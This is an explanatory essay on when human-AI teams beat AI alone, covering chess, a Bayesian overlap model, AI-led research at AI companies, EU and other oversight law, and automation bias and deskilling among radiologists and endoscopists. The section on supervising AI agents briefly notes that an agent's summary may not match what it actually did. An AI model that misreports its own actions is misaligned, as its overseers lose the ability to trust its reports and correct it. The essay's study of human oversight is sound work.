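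There is better evidence that some people contributed in earlier years. Aleksandr Dronov of Russia won the 22nd, 27th and 29th championships between 2007 and 2018. His opponents could use much the same engines, so his three titles suggest that he had an advantage other than the engine. This may have been chess judgement, but it may also have been better computers or more hours of work.

Edwards (2023) believes the human contribution continued into his own championship, and writes in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* that his new opening ideas and long-term manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines still fall short on plans that take many moves within a fixed pawn structure, especially between the opening and the middlegame. He is well placed to judge, but he has an interest in the answer, and he did not compare his moves with those an engine would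 have chosen after the same amount of analysis. He spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in the final and only drew it. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that players could still overcome the available tools two years earlier, but that winning has since become very difficult.

Even if a person adds something, more computing power might add just as much. Whether a team beats "the AI alone" then depends on giving both the same hardware. A correspondence player who owns one computer has good reason to compare them that way, but an employer who could spend an expert's salary on more computing power does not.

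### Whether copying the engine makes a team safe

Some chess players argue that a team can never be weaker than its engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. This is true of the best a team could do, since a person who never overrules the engine gets exactly the engine's results.

But people do not always use an engine as well as they could. The physicians in the skin study gave 36 fewer right answers than they would have by copying the AI, and they had no way of knowing in advance which of their disagreements with it were mistakes. The argument works only for people who know when their own judgement is worse than the engine's, and many people who lower a team's score do so because they misjudge this.

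A person who copies an engine's moves can enter one incorrectly or too late. In the final of a World Cup that began in December 2024, one player lost six of his twelve games by exceeding the time limit, according to ICCF. An engine connected directly to the server would be much less likely to do this. Someone using several engines may also get different moves from them, and then still has to choose.

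Perfect copying would not prolong the transitional period anyway, because it only makes the team equal to its engine.

### A model of when the team stops being best

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin and colleagues, formally models when a human-AI team beats the AI alone and how this changes as the AI improves. In the model, a person has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. There are many small, independent clues about it. The person has some and the AI has some, and each averages their own clues into an estimate.

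The model centers on overlap (λ), the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 clues and a doctor already has 60 of them, λ is 0.6, and the doctor can learn only the other 40 from the AI. An AI can therefore be very accurate and still add little to what an expert knows. Overlap may stay roughly constant as the AI improves, because an AI that draws more clues at random from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in the same proportion. Overlap changes if the AI gains access to a new kind of information, such as data from a new sensor.

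People in the model make a mistake economists call correlation neglect. They treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own even when both rest partly on the same clues, so they count the shared clues twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how much this could matter. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. One flag, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance that the patient is ill. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI has merely repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor with correlation neglect would believe it was 83.1% and might start treatment.

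In the general model, k stands for how much everyone knows beforehand, h for how much information the person has and m for how much the AI has. Technically these are precisions, meaning that a larger number gives a less variable estimate. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1/(k + h)
- AI alone: 1/(k + m)
- person with AI: 1/(k + h + m) + 2λm/(k + h + m)²

The first term in the last line is the error the team would have if the person and the AI really had independent information. The second is the error added by overlap, because the errors that the two estimates share do not cancel out when the person combines them.

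Comparing these errors gives a condition for each change of arrangement. The person does better with the AI than without it when

m > (2λ − 1)(k + h).

If λ is below one half, the right side is negative, so even a weak AI helps. If λ is above one half, a weak AI does harm, because it repeats more than it adds. The AI does better alone than with the person when

2λm(k + m) > h(k + h + m).

As m grows, the left side grows in proportion to m² and the right side in proportion to m, so the AI alone eventually outperforms the human and AI together. The table shows where the changes occur if k and h are both 1. When m is 1, the AI has as much information as the person.

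| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | never | m below 2.56 | m above 2.56 |
| 60% | m below 0.40 | m from 0.40 to 1.21 | m above 1.21 |
| 85% | m below 1 | never | m above 1 |

With low overlap, the team is best from the start and stays best until the AI has about two and a half times as much information as the person. With intermediate overlap, the best arrangement is the person alone at first, then the team for a fairly short time, and then the AI alone. With high overlap, which begins at 75% in this example, the best arrangement changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone once the AI is ahead.

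The AI alone wins in this model only because people misuse its advice by double-counting the clues they share with it. Someone who discounted those clues correctly would never make the AI's estimate worse, however good it became, and would improve it for as long as they knew something the AI did not. This narrows the copying argument to people who double-count. Teaching people to discount shared evidence could therefore lengthen the transitional period, as could an interface that separates what is new to them from what they already know. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the shared evidence itself.

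The model makes two simplifying assumptions that affect its predictions. It assumes that people never learn from experience how far to trust the AI. It also treats a better AI as one with more clues, which suits diagnosis better than chess, where both partners see the whole board and the engine is better because it calculates more. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real professions to future work, so nobody can yet use the model to predict how long the transitional period will last in a given profession.

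### Whether transitional periods are short

A looser account, called "cyborg periods", divides the automation of any task into three stages. In the human period, people do the task better than AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, people's contribution is negligible or negative. Tasks go through these stages at different times, so on this account AI does not overtake people on a single date. The Bayesian model supports the sequence when overlap is intermediate, but its other two patterns each skip a stage.

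The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a human and a machine together beat the machine alone only for a short period. In comments reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he estimated that this period lasted barely a decade in chess, and thought it would have been shorter if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. He gave it a year at best in Go. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in 2016 through a misjudgement that a top player might have noticed, but Gwern thought a human partner would only have been a liability by the time a later version played Ke Jie. The title of avturchin's post goes much further, claiming that no useful combination of people and machines will last more than ten years. In the quoted comments, Gwern discusses only chess and Go, which he calls "not very comforting precedents".

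Gwern's estimate of a decade for chess is plausible for games that last an hour or two. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had promoted human-computer chess teams as a model for future work, found it hard by 2013 to see much advantage in them, though Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a good operator with an engine could beat the strongest computer alone. Correspondence chess gives people far more time to find something the engine has missed, and if Edwards is right about his own games, they were still adding something in 2022, almost 25 years after León.

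In the replies to avturchin's post, norswap objected that board games are a poor guide to other work, because players have a limited set of moves and can see everything relevant. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from the same games when the results seemed encouraging. This criticism is fair, and it means that the early success of chess teams is no evidence that people will always have a place beside machines. But Gwern's reply does not answer norswap's objection, which applies equally to predictions that a human and a machine together will beat the machine alone only briefly in every kind of work.

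The Bayesian model gives a reason to take norswap's objection seriously. By talking to and examining a patient, a doctor learns things that may never enter the records an AI reads. As long as the doctor has such information to add, the transitional period can continue, even if the AI is better at interpreting everything in the records. The period would shorten if the AI could watch and listen to the consultation. Open-ended work also lacks an agreed score, so people may disagree for years about whether the period has ended, as chess players did even though chess has one.

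### AI research as a transition under way

AI companies are now going through such a transition in their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The remaining 74% also includes work done with AI, since Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

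OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

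Both companies reported these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's figure is closer to a test of the transitional period, because it suggests that many tasks would have failed if nobody had stepped in. But some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, and only a comparison with similar tasks left entirely to the agents could show how many. Anthropic's figure measures who leads the work. It could rise because Claude now does better without human leadership, or because the company accepts somewhat worse results to get them faster.

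Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who work outside the companies, tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic has since replaced the model. Still, the results suggest that in mid-2026 AI research needed people to judge whether a finished study was good enough, even when they no longer had to write any of its code.

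## Where the law requires a person to oversee or decide

A law may require a person to take part in a decision even when the AI would decide better alone. These laws differ widely in what they require of that person, but most contain at least one of four kinds of rule.

| Rule | What people must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Be able to stop or overrule the system | Most of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
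| Decision | Decide each case themselves | Canada's directive, for the most serious government decisions |
| Review | Reconsider a case if the person affected asks | Safeguards in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law |
| Confirmation | Check a result separately, in pairs, before anyone acts on it | The AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification |

These rules affect accuracy differently. Under an intervention rule, the system can run by itself while a person monitors it, and its accuracy changes only when someone steps in. A decision rule requires a person to decide every case, so people who are bad at judging when to overrule the AI can lower accuracy across all cases. A review rule involves people only in contested cases. A confirmation rule gives each of two people a veto, which reduces the number of both wrong and right results that get through.

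### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its oversight rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. They also include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, which fall under Annex I. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

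The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not mention making decisions more accurate, so an overseer who slightly lowered a system's average accuracy but prevented dangerous failures could still serve that purpose. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

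Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

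None of this requires a person to decide each case. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), agrees in a non-binding guide to the article, and considers it often neither possible nor desirable for people to intervene in every decision. It adds that the less people can oversee a system, the more checks and the stricter governance it needs.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people also show algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. They warn that providers might therefore encourage people to overrule AI systems too often, for example by having a system express doubt about its answers. The people affected by those decisions would then bear some of the harm. This warning matters because the physicians in the skin study missed far more right answers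 by rejecting the AI's advice than by following it.

It would also be hard to prove that a company had failed to make its overseers aware of the bias. A single bad decision proves little, because a bias shows only over many decisions, and repeating the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that might reveal inattention. They also criticise Article 14 of the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias when the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload.

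Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and each checker rejects 80% of the wrong matches but also 5% of the right ones. After one check, 20 wrong matches and 855 right ones remain. After a second, independent check, 4 wrong matches and about 812 right ones remain. The second check removes 16 false identifications but also rejects about 43 correct ones. Total errors rise, but the second check is still worthwhile if a false identification is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed one. If both checkers make exactly the same mistakes, the second check achieves nothing, which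 is a good reason for the law to require separate verification.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove it in areas where a false match may lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that told a junior doctor to check an AI's output but gave them no power to reject it would breach this duty. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must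 also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them.

When police use AI to identify people after the event, for example in recorded footage, Article 26 also bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. This rule applies even where the law waives the two-person check, but it doesn't specify how much other evidence or human judgement the police need.

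Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because many technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products under Annex I. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy, but now they must support its development.

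Some systems in the areas Annex III covers will fall outside the oversight rules. A provider can decide for itself that a system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still determine it through automation bias. A provider can therefore avoid the rules by relying on a human reviewer, even though such reviewers may defer too much to AI, a risk the Act mentions elsewhere.

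### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore comes close to requiring that a person make these decisions, but under the contract and consent exceptions it requires human review on request instead.

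A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have been responsible under Article 22, since the agency made no final decision and the lender's decision was formally human.

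As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision can count as automated even if the person who takes it has real power to decide differently. They conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Someone who nearly always follows a better AI, such as a loan officer, will make more accurate decisions than someone who often overrules it, but on this reading those decisions are also more likely to count as automated.

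In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package. The change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under a stricter reading of "necessary", a lender with enough staff to assess applications could not easily rely on the exception for contracts. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

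The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, changed its position during the negotiations. Its first draft left Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that the Council's draft of 21 May brought back a rewrite but kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. That draft also moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but does not bind them in the same way. Barczentewicz, who had argued for more far-reaching reform, regrets this.

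The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two institutions adopt a change, the original Article 22 remains in force.

The United Kingdom has already moved further towards review on request. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions automatically, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

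### Rules for particular fields

The AI Act lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is stricter for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close their accounts, and workers can ask for a review. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature took up the issue again in 2026.

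Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any health insurance decision that denies, delays or changes care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI in reviewing requests, and they have more room to automate approvals than denials, where a mistake could deprive a patient of treatment. A law Illinois adopted in 2025 allows therapists to use AI for administrative work but not to let it make therapeutic decisions independently. Therapists must also review and approve any treatment plan it generates. In Utah, by contrast, an AI system prescribes medicine without a physician in the loop.

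Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when a system's decisions have a greater impact. It took effect in April 2019 and was amended in 2021 and 2023 (Shen, Tao and colleagues, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, 2023). Federal departments assign each system one of four impact levels, based on how seriously its decisions affect people and how easily the effects can be reversed. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

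Shen and colleagues also quote clauses of the directive that require departments to test data for bias, monitor outcomes on a schedule and have contingency plans in case the system becomes unavailable. The testing and monitoring can reveal a pattern of errors that an official who sees one case at a time would miss.

Military policy is less specific. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is closer to an intervention rule than to a decision rule, because it does not require a person to approve every target. The presidents of the United States and China went further on nuclear weapons in November 2024, agreeing in a nonbinding political statement that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

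### Decisions that no person need make

The law allows some machines to make decisions that affect people's safety without human approval in each case. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can advise a car in an unusual situation, but they do not approve each turn or each use of the brakes. A rule requiring a person to make these decisions would make no sense, because a person could not approve an emergency stop in time.

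In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The program gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. If it detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist, and otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months. In a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

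The regulator accepted these error rates because the task was narrow and someone had measured them in advance. After a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient and can correct the error before treatment. A missed case is more serious, because the patient may not be screened again for a year. But many patients would otherwise have had no screening, so a specialist who examines every patient is the wrong baseline.

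### Whether a human decision is worth a loss of accuracy

If the AI is more accurate, a rule requiring a person to decide will cause more wrong diagnoses or unjustified refusals, harming the people it was meant to protect. Anyone who argues for such a rule has to answer this objection.

This objection is strongest where we can find out later who was right, as in most diagnoses, and weaker where people disagree about what a correct decision is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, it fails this test because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. But an employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not settle the question by that number alone. Someone has to choose a standard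 before an AI can be shown to be more accurate than a person, and that choice may be part of what the law is meant to leave to people.

The argument from accountability applies even where the right answer is clear. It has three premises:

1. When a decision wrongs someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. An AI cannot answer for a decision, because it cannot pay compensation or be punished.
3. People can answer only for decisions that they made or could have changed.

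If all three premises are true, a person must make every serious decision or at least be able to change it. The third is doubtful. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even though nobody there decided that a particular car should crash, and so can a taxi company for a driverless car. Accountability requires someone who must put things right, but this can be a company that never looked at the individual case.

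The objection about accuracy also applies, since a patient with a missed tumour gains little from knowing which doctor to blame. Accountability can still prevent future harm, because people who must answer for errors have a reason to look for them, but only if they can recognise the errors and do something about them. Otherwise, the rule may create a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could not control. A manufacturer that pays for its system's mistakes has a similar incentive and far more power to fix the system.

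A better argument for human involvement is that people should be able to contest decisions. Someone may know a relevant fact that the system never received, such as the reason for a gap in their employment record. The decision-maker must then be able to listen and, if necessary, depart from the usual criteria, so a person has to fill that role if an AI cannot.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) found support for this view among the public in five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed hypothetical systems that traded explanations, appeals or oversight for greater accuracy in stroke diagnosis, job applicant screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. They saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They feared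 losing what Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system.

The workshops took place in late 2019, and the participants were judging AI by what they thought it could do. Today's language models can read a letter explaining a gap in someone's employment record and respond to its arguments, so the premise that only a person can listen is now much weaker. The remaining question is whether a company or government should give an AI the authority to make exceptions to its rules. One argument against allowing exceptions at all is that they tend to favour people who argue well.

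The need for contestability does not justify having a person decide every case, because review on request can avoid most of the resulting loss in accuracy. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 loan applications and is right 96% of the time, wrongly refusing 20 and wrongly accepting 20. Sixty refused applicants ask for a review, including 15 of the 20 who were wrongly refused. If the reviewer reverses 12 of those 15 refusals but also wrongly reverses 5 of the other 45, the number of errors falls from 40 to 33. The reviewer is right in 52 of the 60 cases (87%), compared with 45 (75%) for the AI. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore improve its decisions, provided that people it wrongly refuses are more likely to ask for a review than those it rightly refuses. Five of the wrongly refused applicants in this example did not ask, and review on request does not help people who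 don't know that they can ask or lack the time.

Some people would object to an automated decision even if it were right and they could appeal. Their argument, which is about dignity, assumes that people are entitled to have someone consider them as individuals when a decision seriously affects their lives, and that a machine cannot do this. If both premises are true, automating such a decision wrongs people even when it benefits them. Woodruff and colleagues' participants had a similar worry, that automation would reduce compassion.

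But giving a patient a worse diagnosis for the sake of their dignity is hardly respectful, especially if they would rather have the better one. Woodruff and colleagues describe earlier citizens' juries in the United Kingdom that valued accuracy above explanations in healthcare but not in the non-medical situations they considered. If the right to human consideration belongs to the person affected, that person should usually be able to waive it, as the GDPR's consent exception allows. Waiving the right works for patients who have a real choice, but less well for a job applicant who must accept automated screening to be considered, and not at all for someone targeted by an autonomous weapon.

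Another version of the argument concerns society as a whole. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to accept occasional human error to keep power over decisions from shifting to AI. A majority could reasonably make that choice, much as it accepts the errors of elected governments. However, the people harmed by the errors have not necessarily agreed to it, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that wrong overrides may violate their rights. The larger AI's advantage in accuracy, the harder it is to justify imposing this harm on them.

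The argument from rare failures, unlike the others, is that a person can improve outcomes. It has three premises: average accuracy is a poor measure of rare failures that do great harm, a person will notice such a failure, and they can act in time. AESIA gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood, so the system proposes the wrong dose. If all three premises are true, the objection is much weaker.

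A software fault can also affect thousands of people at once, whereas officials who decide cases separately are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time. But this is mainly a reason to have someone monitor results and be able to stop the system, as Article 14 requires. Someone watching the totals would notice if refusals of benefit claims doubled overnight, which a clerk handling one claim at a time might miss. Making the clerk decide every claim would reduce accuracy on ordinary claims and give little protection against the rare failure.

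## Whether people can supervise a system that outperforms them

Laws that require human oversight assume that a person can recognise a bad decision and stop it. This is hard to take for granted when the system is better at the task than the person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits, and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". A computer takes over a job because it does it better than the operator, who must then monitor whether the computer is doing it well. If the operator's judgement was too poor to make these decisions, it is unclear which of the computer's decisions the operator should reject.

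### One decision from alert to intervention

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read screening mammograms, and a radiologist can overrule it. The AI rates one scan as normal although it shows a small tumour. A second program detects a change from the patient's previous scan and alerts the radiologist. To correct the mistake, the radiologist must have enough information and enough time, stay attentive although most alerts are false, avoid deferring to the AI, recognise the tumour, and have the authority to call the patient back. If each of the six conditions holds nine times out of ten, given the ones before it, the radiologist corrects the mistake only 53% of the time (0.9 to the power of six). Making one condition certain raises the figure only to 59%.

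The alert may tell the radiologist that the scans differ without showing where. People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, tend to get too much information instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a stream of plans, reasoning and messages that arrives faster than anyone can review it. Reading only the agent's summary is risky, because it may not match what the agent did. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods are technically better. Close supervision can therefore reduce the performance that made the system worth having.

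Supervisors need time as much as they need information. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over after an alarm has had no such preparation. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The radiologist has more time, but every minute spent comparing two scans delays the next patient.

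People stop paying attention because errors are rare. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. If the AI misses one tumour in every 1,000 scans and a radiologist reviews 50 scans a day, the radiologist will encounter a miss about once every 20 working days, and less often as the AI improves. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails.

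Making people do something at regular intervals is not enough to keep them alert. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues describe a modern version, "approval fatigue", in which users of an agent approve so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

### Automation bias among radiologists

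Even an attentive radiologist with enough time may accept an AI's answer because the AI gave it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

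| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The override condition compares the share of the AI's errors that people correct with the share of its right answers that they spoil. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 scans, so the ratio of these shares had to exceed 2.3 for radiologists to improve on them. The very experienced radiologists had a ratio of about 2.6 (45.5% against 17.7%), just above the threshold. The inexperienced ones had a ratio of about 1, so they were about as likely to depart from a right suggestion as from a wrong one.

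The experiment probably overstates how often this does harm in a clinic, where an AI that was wrong on 30% of scans would soon be withdrawn. It also compares different scans, and those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this second problem by having nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) in the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern matches the mammography results.

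People who change their minds after seeing an AI's answer are not always biased. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training why they had revised their assessments. When they changed a rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked because the AI drew attention to it, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. When a hospital records that a radiologist and an AI confidently agree, it may therefore not have two independent opinions, because the radiologist's confidence may come from the AI.

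### Whether supervision erodes skill

Experience offered some protection in both experiments, so it matters whether people lose it by working with AI. Bainbridge argued that they would. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal operation. She reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

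The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

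Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The study adjusted for both differences but not for the doctors' workload. It counted 795 examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while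 pulling the instrument out. Without it, we can't tell whether doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas or had spent less time looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of almost 28 years. A change of habit seems more likely. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved over a shorter distance when they used detection software. Doctors who had come to expect the software to mark growths might search less actively on days when it was off. That would harm patients as much as a loss of skill would, but it should be easier to reverse.

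A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory to identify the type of growth.

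| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced, adenomas | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there was little evidence of lasting improvement. The increase from the first phase to their later rate of 36.3% almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the seven doctors, whose rates had been below the group's average from the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the overall rate.

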